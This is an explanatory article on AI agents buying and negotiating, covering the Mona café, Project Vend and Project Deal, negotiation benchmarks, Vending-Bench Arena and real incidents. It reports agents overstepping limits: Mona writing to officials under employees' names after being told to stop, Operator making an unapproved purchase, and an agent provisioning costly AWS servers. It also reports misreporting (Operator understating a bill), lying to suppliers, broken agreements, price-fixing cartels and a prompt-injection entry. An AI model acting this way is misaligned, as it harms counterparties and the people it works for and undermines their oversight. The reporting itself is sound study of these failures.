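Mona was much worse at buying supplies. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' description of the first week of inventory, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

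Mona, an AI chatbot running a coffee shop, ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. AFP's *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that the baristas' display of odd purchases included 15 kg of canned tomatoes and 10 litres of cooking oil. Nothing on the menu used either. Other purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, four first-aid kits and nine litres of coconut milk.

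The order for 6,000 napkins was less strange than it sounds, because napkins keep. AFP counted 50 to 80 customers a day that spring, so at two napkins each, the supply would last five to nine weeks. The tomatoes and eggs were worse purchases because the café couldn't use them in any quantity.

Mona mistimed its bread orders. It missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times, according to PYMNTS, and then placed expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One delivery arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. The baristas had far too much bread on some days and had to take sandwiches off the menu on others.

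Some leftover bread is a sign of good management. Suppose a sandwich earns $4 and the bread for an unsold one costs $1. Stock theory says the café should order enough bread to meet demand on this share of days:

$4 ÷ ($4 + $1) = 80%

Missing the deadline costs a café more than having bread left over. If 20 customers want sandwiches and there is no bread, the café loses $80, while 20 unwanted portions of bread cost it $20. A well-run café would therefore have bread left over on most days.

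Mona also placed ten separate orders in 48 hours with one supplier of disposables, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Even if the price of each item had been excellent, the café would still have paid too much for delivery.

#### The money, and a change of model

AP reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs. The odd purchases probably cost a few hundred dollars in total at ordinary wholesale prices, so they account for little of the drop in funds.

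In June, a screen in the café listed a starting budget of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) and a remaining balance of 18,486 kronor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon Labs may have added money since May, or the two reports may count the budget differently.

By then, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, told Nextgov/FCW that Mona now checked stock down to the box. But the agent hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable on the day of the visit. The new model may have been more careful, or it may have had too little money left to overbuy, and one visit isn't enough to tell which.

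Mona still got physical details wrong. It booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. It arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. This may be the same delivery that PYMNTS describes. Grzelczak had also asked for a sandwich fridge, but Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. Sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead only after Grzelczak pointed this out.

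The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. With so few customers, the café would throw away most of a fresh food order that made sense in April.

### Forgotten orders, missing records and unused knowledge

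Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the ordering problems on Mona's "limited context window". She told AP that once an old order drops out of the window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". A human manager who forgot an order would see the boxes, but Mona depended on messages and records. Its software woke it every 30 minutes to read email and make decisions, according to Qahwa World, so it had 48 chances a day to repeat an order.

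Forgetting is a good explanation for repeated purchases of the same thing, and may account for the surplus bread and toilet paper. It is a weaker explanation for ten orders in 48 hours. Mona woke 96 times in that period, and a context window of a million tokens, which several current models have, would hold about 25 pages of text per waking. But Andon Labs may have used a much smaller window to save money. Or Mona may have remembered its earlier orders and bought each item as the need came up, without considering the delivery fee.

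In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' 2025 test of models running a simulated vending business, models forgot orders and misread delivery schedules. But the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

Memory has even less to do with the eggs, because Mona ordered them in the first week, when it had few orders to forget. A missing record is a more likely cause. An equipment list includes the oven and the coffee machine but doesn't record that there is no stove, so the agent has to notice the gap or ask. It also has to check who can let in the 5 a.m. delivery, since suppliers don't usually know who has the key.

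These gaps were easy to fill. Mona could message its baristas at any time, and AFP reports that it did so at all hours of the night. A photo of the kitchen would have shown it had no stove.

The rest of the egg story suggests that the model didn't use knowledge it had. High-speed ovens usually combine hot air with microwaves, and language models are trained on many warnings about microwaving eggs in their shells. If someone had asked Mona whether that was safe, it would almost certainly have said no. But the staff's complaint raised a different question, how to cook eggs without a stove, and the oven was a plausible answer.

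Mona had created the menu, so it had a record of how the tomatoes would be used. It responded to the spoilage by choosing canned tomatoes, which last for years, but failed to account for that use. Canned tomatoes are soft and wet, which is fine in a sauce but bad in a sandwich.

A researcher could easily test this explanation by describing the café to the same model in a new session and asking whether 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes would suit its sandwiches. If the model objects, it had the knowledge when it placed the order, and a longer memory would not have helped. The published accounts describe no such test, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for these cases.

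### Project Vend's stated limits

The first phase of Project Vend, the office shop that Anthropic set up with Andon Labs in 2025, is a useful comparison. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and weaker model than Mona's, but its instructions included the shop's capacity. They said that about ten products fit in each slot of the machine and about 30 of each product fit in storage, and that Claudius should not order much more than that.

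Anthropic also gave Claudius tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in the context window. Claudius monitored its stock and reordered items when they ran low. Anthropic listed many of the agent's failings, but did not list any order that was too big for the shop.

This is encouraging, but a fridge is easier to manage than a kitchen. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop by hand, so people who knew the size of the fridge handled every order. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from one line of instructions.

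The stated limit also covered only space. Claudius's worst fall in net worth came from buying a lot of metal cubes, which fitted in the shop, and selling them for less than it had paid.

Agents also sometimes fail to act on physical facts they have. A customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, but Claudius changed nothing. It also told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

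### Tests of physical reasoning

Andon Labs has begun to test spatial reasoning directly. In Blueprint-Bench 2, models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. The company reported the "first signs of 3D spatial intelligence" in language models, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, did better than Gemini Robotics ER, which Google designed for robots. In Butter-Bench, an earlier test in which language models controlled robots, the models understood commands but made frequent mistakes.

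Spatial reasoning is useful to a procurement agent. With it, the caterer's agent could estimate from a few phone pictures that the storeroom holds four pallets. But it would not have prevented the café's mistake with the tomatoes, because choosing sandwich ingredients doesn't require knowing the layout of a room.

A more relevant test would give an agent a kitchen's equipment list, its menu and an order that doesn't suit them. In half the trials the researcher would only tell the agent to place the order, and in the other half would ask it whether the kitchen could use the goods. The difference in how often the agent noticed the mismatch would measure how much knowledge it leaves unused. Sajja and Zimmermann's catering agents mostly wrote clauses for short deliveries only when prompted, which suggests that the difference could be large.

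### Suppliers and officials who never agreed to take part

Mona's mistakes took up other people's time. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. When it applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, it included its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back.

Willison finds these experiments interesting but thinks it is unethical to take up the time of people who haven't chosen to take part. He wants companies that run such experiments to have a person check any outgoing action that affects someone else.

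New café owners may also draw bad sketches and change their orders, but they find it tiring and embarrassing to send a fourth urgent email, which an agent can do with almost no effort. Suppliers were at least earning money from Mona. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name to get a faster answer. The company told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name.

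In general, however, Andon Labs holds that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", according to its company profile, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. The company presents the café as a controlled experiment that exposes failures before agents work without oversight. Andon Labs said its account of the first two weeks was meant to show what AI can do and "where human judgment is still needed", in an extract quoted by lukaspetersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The company formally employs the baristas, so their jobs don't depend on Mona alone.

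These arguments explain why the experiment is worth running and show that the staff have some protection, but they don't address Willison's point about the police and the suppliers. If every order had needed a person's approval, the eggs would probably never have arrived and Andon Labs would have learned less. But Andon Labs could have checked permit applications and urgent emails to outsiders while still letting Mona make mistakes with grocery orders.

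### The landed cost of the gloves

The caterer's gloves are the right product, but there are too many of them, and landed cost includes the expense of storing the excess. Suppose the first year's 1,000 cases arrive together on 20 pallets of 50 cases each. The storeroom holds four pallets, so the other 16 go to an outside warehouse that charges $20 a month per pallet.

| First-year cost | Calculation | Amount |
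|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 1,000 × $40 | $40,000 |
| Freight | One delivery | $2,000 |
| Outside storage | 16 pallets × $20 × 12 months | $3,840 |
| Total | | $45,840 |

The caterer uses only 200 of the 1,000 cases in the year, so it has paid about $229 for each case it uses, although the average over the whole order, $45.84 per case, still looks like a good price. The 200 cases the manager asked for would have fit on exactly four pallets, filling the storeroom with no outside storage costs.

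The storage figure is slightly too high, because the kitchens empty one pallet every three months and the caterer could then bring in another. That would save $360 and lower the cost to about $227 a case.

A more serious objection is that the $229 is right only if the 800 leftover cases are worthless. If the gloves keep for five years and this is the only delivery, the caterer can use them all. It would pay for outside storage of 12 pallets in the second year, eight in the third and four in the fourth, which adds $5,760 and brings the total to $51,600, or $51.60 a case. Buying 200 cases a year at the full $50 limit, with freight at the same $2 a case, would cost $52 a case. So even if every case gets used, storage costs nearly as much as the discount saves, and the caterer has tied up $40,000 in gloves to save 40 cents a case.

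The best outcome isn't possible under the contract, because another 1,000 cases arrive in both the second and third years. Over the three years, freight and outside storage add $29,040 to the $120,000 for the gloves, and the kitchens use 600 cases. If the caterer always uses its oldest gloves first, it finishes the first delivery just as those gloves expire. It then has one year to use the second delivery before it expires, and another year for the third. It uses 1,400 cases in all. The other 1,600, which cost $64,000, expire in the warehouse, and the caterer has to pay to have them removed.

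## What changes when the seller is also a bot?

The seller's bot also had to agree to the glove deal. A salesperson might have asked whether a small caterer really wanted 3,000 cases, but the bot never did.

### What a human seller does besides selling

Sellers have a financial reason to question an odd order, because a customer who can't use the goods tends to return them or pay late. But they don't always question it. A salesperson on commission may welcome a three-year contract even if it seems odd, and many companies already take orders through web forms that nobody reads until someone packs the goods.

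People also slow a negotiation down. If a salesperson answers an email the next morning, the kitchen manager has an afternoon to mention that the storeroom is full. Two bots can exchange several offers in less than a minute. Liang and Xu point out that in real deals between agents, most of the waiting comes from human review and approval. A company that removes the review also loses the time when somebody might have noticed a mistake.

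A salesperson who has served the caterer for years knows roughly how many gloves it uses. A bot with access to the seller's sales records could estimate this more reliably, but the seller may prefer not to give it access, because knowing a customer's needs can weaken the seller's position in a dispute over a mistake.

### Two bots nearly always reach a deal

Liang and Xu tested how language models bargain over a supply contract when the buyer knows more about demand than the seller does. The agents must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

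In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, the total gain the two sides could have shared. They took an average of 2.98 rounds. Liang and Xu compared this with a game-theory benchmark of 1.25 rounds, which assumes that both sides reason perfectly and expect the other to do the same.

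The extra rounds look expensive in the study's main results because the researchers told the agents that each round of delay reduced a deal's value. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a dollar agreed in the second round is worth 90 cents, and in the third round 81 cents. Liang and Xu treat this discounting as a stress test. In practice, a company whose agents need three rounds instead of one loses a few seconds.

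The contracts that lost money for one side are a bigger concern. The researchers had told the agents to reject any such contract.

| Type of model | Negotiations that ended in agreement | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline (older models) | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

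Nearly all the bad deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two models that don't reason before they answer. Bad deals made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason first.

Buyers made more of these mistakes than sellers because their calculations are harder. A seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs. A buyer that orders 80 units might calculate that they will bring in 80 × $60, or $4,800, and accept a price of $4,700. But demand varies, and when it exceeds 80 the buyer has no more units to sell. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 80 units and a standard deviation of ten, as in the high-demand version of the game, the buyer will sell about 76 units on average and take in $4,560. It should therefore expect to lose $140 on the contract instead of earning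 $100.

The 98.9% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because both sides could gain from a deal in every negotiation, and the benchmark reached one every time. Real buyers sometimes have to walk away, and Zhu and colleagues' count of budget violations shows that weaker agents can fail to do so.

#### Friendly agents and ruthless ones

A negotiating competition run largely from MIT tested whether an agent's manner matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice over each of three deals: a chair sale, a rental contract and an employment contract. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness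 in pursuing one's own interests).

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points than cold agents in the negotiations that ended in agreement. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but their negotiations ran longer, and long negotiations were more likely to fail. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions said that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it gained little from its toughness. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much value as it could.

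The value of friendliness depends on the competition's rules, which didn't let an agent try another partner after a negotiation failed. Suppose a tough agent saves a buyer $1,000 when it gets a deal, which happens 60% of the time, and a friendly agent saves $800 and gets a deal 95% of the time. With one supplier, the friendly agent saves $760 on average and the tough one $600. If each can approach a second supplier after a failure, the tough agent saves $840 on average and the friendly one $798. A caterer can buy gloves from many suppliers, so it loses less from a failed negotiation than the contestants did.

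The competition also scored agents on how satisfied the other agent said it was, which lowered the ranking of "Inject+Voss", the entry that used prompt injection to extract its rivals' private positions. It was one of the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction. In a real one-off purchase, a bot's dissatisfaction doesn't affect the buyer unless the seller keeps a record and acts on it. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, so they couldn't measure the effects of a bad reputation.

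The overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its priorities and its walk-away point before each of nearly 400 negotiations. People know they should do this but seldom have time.

### Who gets the better price?

In Project Deal, the office marketplace where Claude models traded employees' belongings, Anthropic tested what happens when one side has a better model. It recruited 69 employees in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Their agents posted offers and haggled in the company's Slack, and software randomly chose which agent acted next.

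Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four. The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

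The experiment let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost sellers about 13% of that price per deal and buyers about 12%. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person.

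The participants didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results they got with Opus. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have come up about a third of the time. A company can't see the price a better agent would have negotiated, so it could lose money this way for years without noticing.

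In Zhu and colleagues' simulated retail bargaining, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more, according to Stanford HAI. The figure may be smaller because both agents knew the product's retail price, while a second-hand ruby has no list price to limit overpayment. Gloves do have a market price, so 2%, or $180 on a $9,000 order, is probably the better guide for the caterer.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and no significant effect remained once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices. Dominant agents did claim more value in the MIT competition, but it included far more negotiations, which made a small effect easier to detect.

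#### The model's maker and the prompt

A more capable model doesn't always win. Liang and Xu had three companies' flagship models negotiate in pairs, with each playing both buyer and seller. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also a strong model, kept only 27% when it sold to the other two. The researchers don't know what in the models' training caused these differences. To learn how its agent will perform, a company has to test it against other companies' models, in the role it will play.

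The prompt also affected the split. When the researchers made the seller less patient than the buyer, with a discount factor of 0.4 for the seller and 0.9 for the buyer, the buyer got 70.9% of the surplus. When they swapped the discount factors, the buyer got 40.2%. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the gains. But all the factors they deliberately varied explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience explains about 14% of the total. Both agents also knew each other's discount factors, whereas a real seller would have to rely on what the buyer says about its patience.

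### The first offer usually wins

Buyers normally protect themselves from a bad price by comparing offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this in a simulated market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers look for meals or building work among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Each customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives proposals and pays for one.

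Each customer wants particular items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The study scores a purchase like this:

Customer's gain = value of the need × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price, so a customer who wants a $20 meal gains $20 from the right restaurant at that price and loses $20 at the wrong one.

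Every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models, but they had trouble waiting for offers that hadn't arrived yet.

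Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better. But agents also did worse with more businesses to choose from. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early proposal from one of them.

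For the caterer, this would favour suppliers that use bots. If its agent asks five companies for a quote at 4 p.m. and only one has a bot, that company's offer arrives within seconds. The other four may have better prices, but their salespeople will answer in the morning, after the agent has bought the gloves.

Some models also believed sellers' false claims about themselves. Businesses that invented awards and customer numbers got extra orders from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, but almost no extra orders from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-14B sometimes bought from several businesses with no basis for choosing them. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

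### Suppliers that cheat and rivals that fix prices

Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to its original vending simulation, lasts much longer. The agent starts with $500, runs a simulated vending business for a year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the new version includes adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. An agent therefore has to recognise an inflated quote and find another supplier when an order doesn't arrive.

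Claude Opus 5 led the table in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times as much, but it calculated that figure rather than observing people play the game. The score depends on pricing and customer service as well as buying, so a low balance doesn't show that the agent bought badly.

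#### A price floor of $2.15

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. Three models took part in a round on 24 July 2026. They knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. Each agent had an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At the agreed price, each agent sells 100 bottles and makes $65. An agent that charges a cent less sells all 300 and makes $192.

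Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than either rival, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. It also told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere when it had none. A company whose agent did this in a real purchase might be held responsible for the false statement. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Several reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), give Opus 5's competition result as $11,182, but TechFeed identifies that as its solo score.

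Bad behaviour didn't always lead to a win. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, a small part of its final balance.

Some models have been more willing to collude than others. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and had sent its competitors to expensive suppliers. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier versions and also earned less. Soon afterwards, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. It went ahead after writing in its reasoning that the plan was "technically collusion". Opus 4.8 accepted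 such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. However, GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the $2.15 floor. A company therefore can't assume that an updated model will behave as the previous one did.

#### What price-fixing would do to a buyer

A buyer's agent has difficulty detecting a cartel because it treats several similar quotations as evidence of the market price. Suppose five glove suppliers would normally compete down to $40 a case, but their bots have agreed not to go below $45. The caterer's agent sees five quotations between $45 and $47 and accepts the lowest, which is within its $50 limit. The caterer pays $1,000 too much for 200 cases.

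Other simulations have also produced cartels. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents could message one another during eight-round auctions. All the models used the messages to agree on prices and enforce them, although their instructions didn't suggest it.

Bots may be able to fix prices without messaging each other. *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a Wharton study in which trading programs did this in simulated markets. The programs learned by trial and error and weren't language models. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) examines the same risk in a market where Google's Gemini set the output of two firms. Each firm could see past prices and quantities but not its rival's profits or strategy, and the researchers varied how competitive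 the prompt sounded. Competition law deals much more easily with an explicit agreement, such as the emails in the Arena, than with two programs that have each learned not to cut prices.

#### What invented suppliers can show

A simulation is a good way to show that a type of failure is possible. Researchers can give every model the same suppliers, repeat the year several times and read every message, none of which they could do in a real market. If one model pays inflated quotations and another doesn't, the difference probably comes from the models.

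A simulation with invented suppliers is a poor guide to how often the failure would happen in a real business. An invented supplier behaves as its designers imagined, and it has no other customers, no reputation and no lawyer. If the designers make one supplier in three dishonest, an agent will meet far more dishonest suppliers than most buyers do. Real suppliers might also refuse to deal again with an agent that lied to them.

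Retail Systems reported that the models also knew they were in a simulation. This may have made them more ruthless, because breaking a promise in a game hurts nobody, or better behaved, if they expected someone to read the results. Andon Labs' co-founder nevertheless concluded that even the most advanced models need human supervision to run a real business. This seems at odds with the company's statement that safety from humans in the loop is a mirage.

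### When prices and orders feed on each other

Two automated systems can produce an absurd result even if neither is sophisticated or designed to deceive. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, while the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in.

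Each time both programs had updated, the price had changed by this factor:

0.998 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27

The price therefore rose by about 27% a round. At that rate, a $100 book costs about $1,070 after ten rounds and more than $20 million after 52. The actual price peaked at about $23.7 million before someone noticed and reset it. Each rule was sensible on its own, but neither program had a maximum price.

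Prices rise without limit if the two sellers' factors multiply to more than 1, and fall until someone sets a minimum if they multiply to less. If both sellers had multiplied by 0.998, for example, the price would have dropped by about 0.4% a round, and by a third after 100 rounds.

The caterer's $50 limit would protect it from a spiral like this, since its agent would stop buying. A long contract whose price follows another seller's list price would be more dangerous, because the caterer would already have agreed to pay whatever the formula produced. A language model would probably recognise a $20 million textbook as an error, but it might well accept a rise from $40 to $51 as a change in the market.

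#### Orders that grow along the supply chain

Quantities can escalate too. Suppose the caterer, a distributor and a manufacturer each have only one customer and an agent that keeps four weeks' stock, based on the latest week's demand. The kitchens have been using four cases of gloves a week, and one week they use five.

| Company | Cases its customer takes | Extra cases to raise its stock | Cases it orders or makes |
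|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer | 5 | 4 × (5 − 4) = 4 | 9 |
| Distributor | 9 | 4 × (9 − 4) = 20 | 29 |
| Manufacturer | 29 | 4 × (29 − 4) = 100 | 129 |

One extra case in the kitchens has led the manufacturer to make 129 cases instead of four. The next week, the kitchens use five cases again, and the caterer orders five. The distributor now has more stock than it wants and orders nothing, so the manufacturer has no sales.

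Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, and people cause it too. Business schools have demonstrated it for decades with the "beer game", in which students run the stages of a supply chain and usually end up with far too much stock or none. Human managers can ask a customer why its order has doubled, but agents that pass on only quantities can't, and they can overreact for several rounds before anyone checks the warehouse.

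Tests suggest that language models would have the same problem when ordering stock. In experiments by Liu and co-authors (2025, not the team that tested contracts with several terms), models chased demand, ordering more after a busy period and less after a quiet one. Liang and Xu, who summarise that work, add that more capable models sometimes overthought the task and made less rational choices. These tests covered single inventory decisions. In a chain of companies, each agent's exaggerated orders would become the next agent's demand, as in the table.

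Asking for quotations can also make demand look larger than it is. If the caterer's agent asks five suppliers' bots for 200 cases each, the requests add up to 1,000 cases, though the caterer needs only 200. One supplier will make the sale, so any bot that orders stock before the caterer decides risks buying cases the caterer won't take.

### The case for letting bots trade

The strongest argument for bot-to-bot trade is that most small purchases are never negotiated. At the Claude prices given earlier, a short exchange with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 20 cents. For $4, the caterer's agent could ask 20 suppliers for their best price on 200 cases. If that saves $1 a case, the caterer is $196 better off, and no human buyer would have made 20 phone calls for that gain.

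Agents can also ask about things a catalogue leaves out, such as whether a supplier will split a pallet or deliver before lunch. In Magentic Marketplace, this helped agents running on the leading models, with an ordinary search tool, do better for their customers than a buyer who chose the cheapest business with the right items but knew nothing about its other features. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

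Participants in Project Deal were broadly satisfied, even though one ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. But they were volunteers from an AI company spending money they had been given, and their fairness ratings were the same whether their agent had done well or badly. Their satisfaction is therefore better evidence that agents save people trouble than that agents get good prices.

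In the glove deal, the caterer's agent could have asked 19 other suppliers for a price on 200 cases before it accepted the seller's offer. If those suppliers also used bots, it could have had most of the answers within minutes.

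## What do incident reports show, and what do they leave out?

Other companies' mistakes could have warned the caterer, but companies rarely publish them. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, well-documented case of a large loss from two companies' bots negotiating with each other. Most published incidents involve private shoppers or people experimenting with agents, and many of the larger sums were not purchases.

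### Two orders of eggs

In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire gave his AI agent a photo of a shopping list and received 72 eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange Smith posted online. The agent had chosen four cartons of 18 and found no note explaining why. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that eggs weren't on the list, the agent agreed that it had added them for no reason.

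We can learn little about the cause from this exchange, because the agent's first explanation was a guess and its second repeated what Smith had just told it. The agent's remark that it had put the eggs "in the cart you checked out" is more useful. If that is right, the agent only had authority to fill a cart, and Smith approved the order himself without noticing the eggs. Landymore gives no price and mentions no refund. The shop had no reason to query the order either, since 72 eggs is a normal quantity for a large family or a small café.

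The reporter Geoffrey Fowler had a similar experience in February 2025 with Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. According to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then went to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and the other $18.24 was for delivery, service, priority handling, a bag and a tip.

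Fowler never told Operator to buy anything, but he had logged in to his grocery accounts so that it could search them, and his credit cards were saved there. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards, which were supposed to make the agent ask before any purchase, had failed. Fowler found out from an alert on his phone. Operator did report the purchase, but it gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. A company that tracked spending through its agent's messages would have missed more than a third of this bill.

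The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry for the egg purchase. The article about the purchase also describes Operator looking for a cheaper internet plan for Fowler and mistaking a saving of $13 a month for the price. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator corrected itself and found in the small print that the plan would go up by $16 after an introductory period. An incident database doesn't record bad deals that an agent spotted, so nobody can use it to work out how often agents fail.

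A third case is known only from a brief second-hand account. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) reports that a woman asked an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent used her refund to order one without the usual confirmation step.

### Servers for a hobby network

The best-documented case of runaway spending outside a planned experiment began in May 2026, when someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and asked it to index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the point of view of the network's members. The agent introduced itself as friendly and said it had a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

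According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five large servers, each with a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its setup file repeatedly, creating another copy of the system each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

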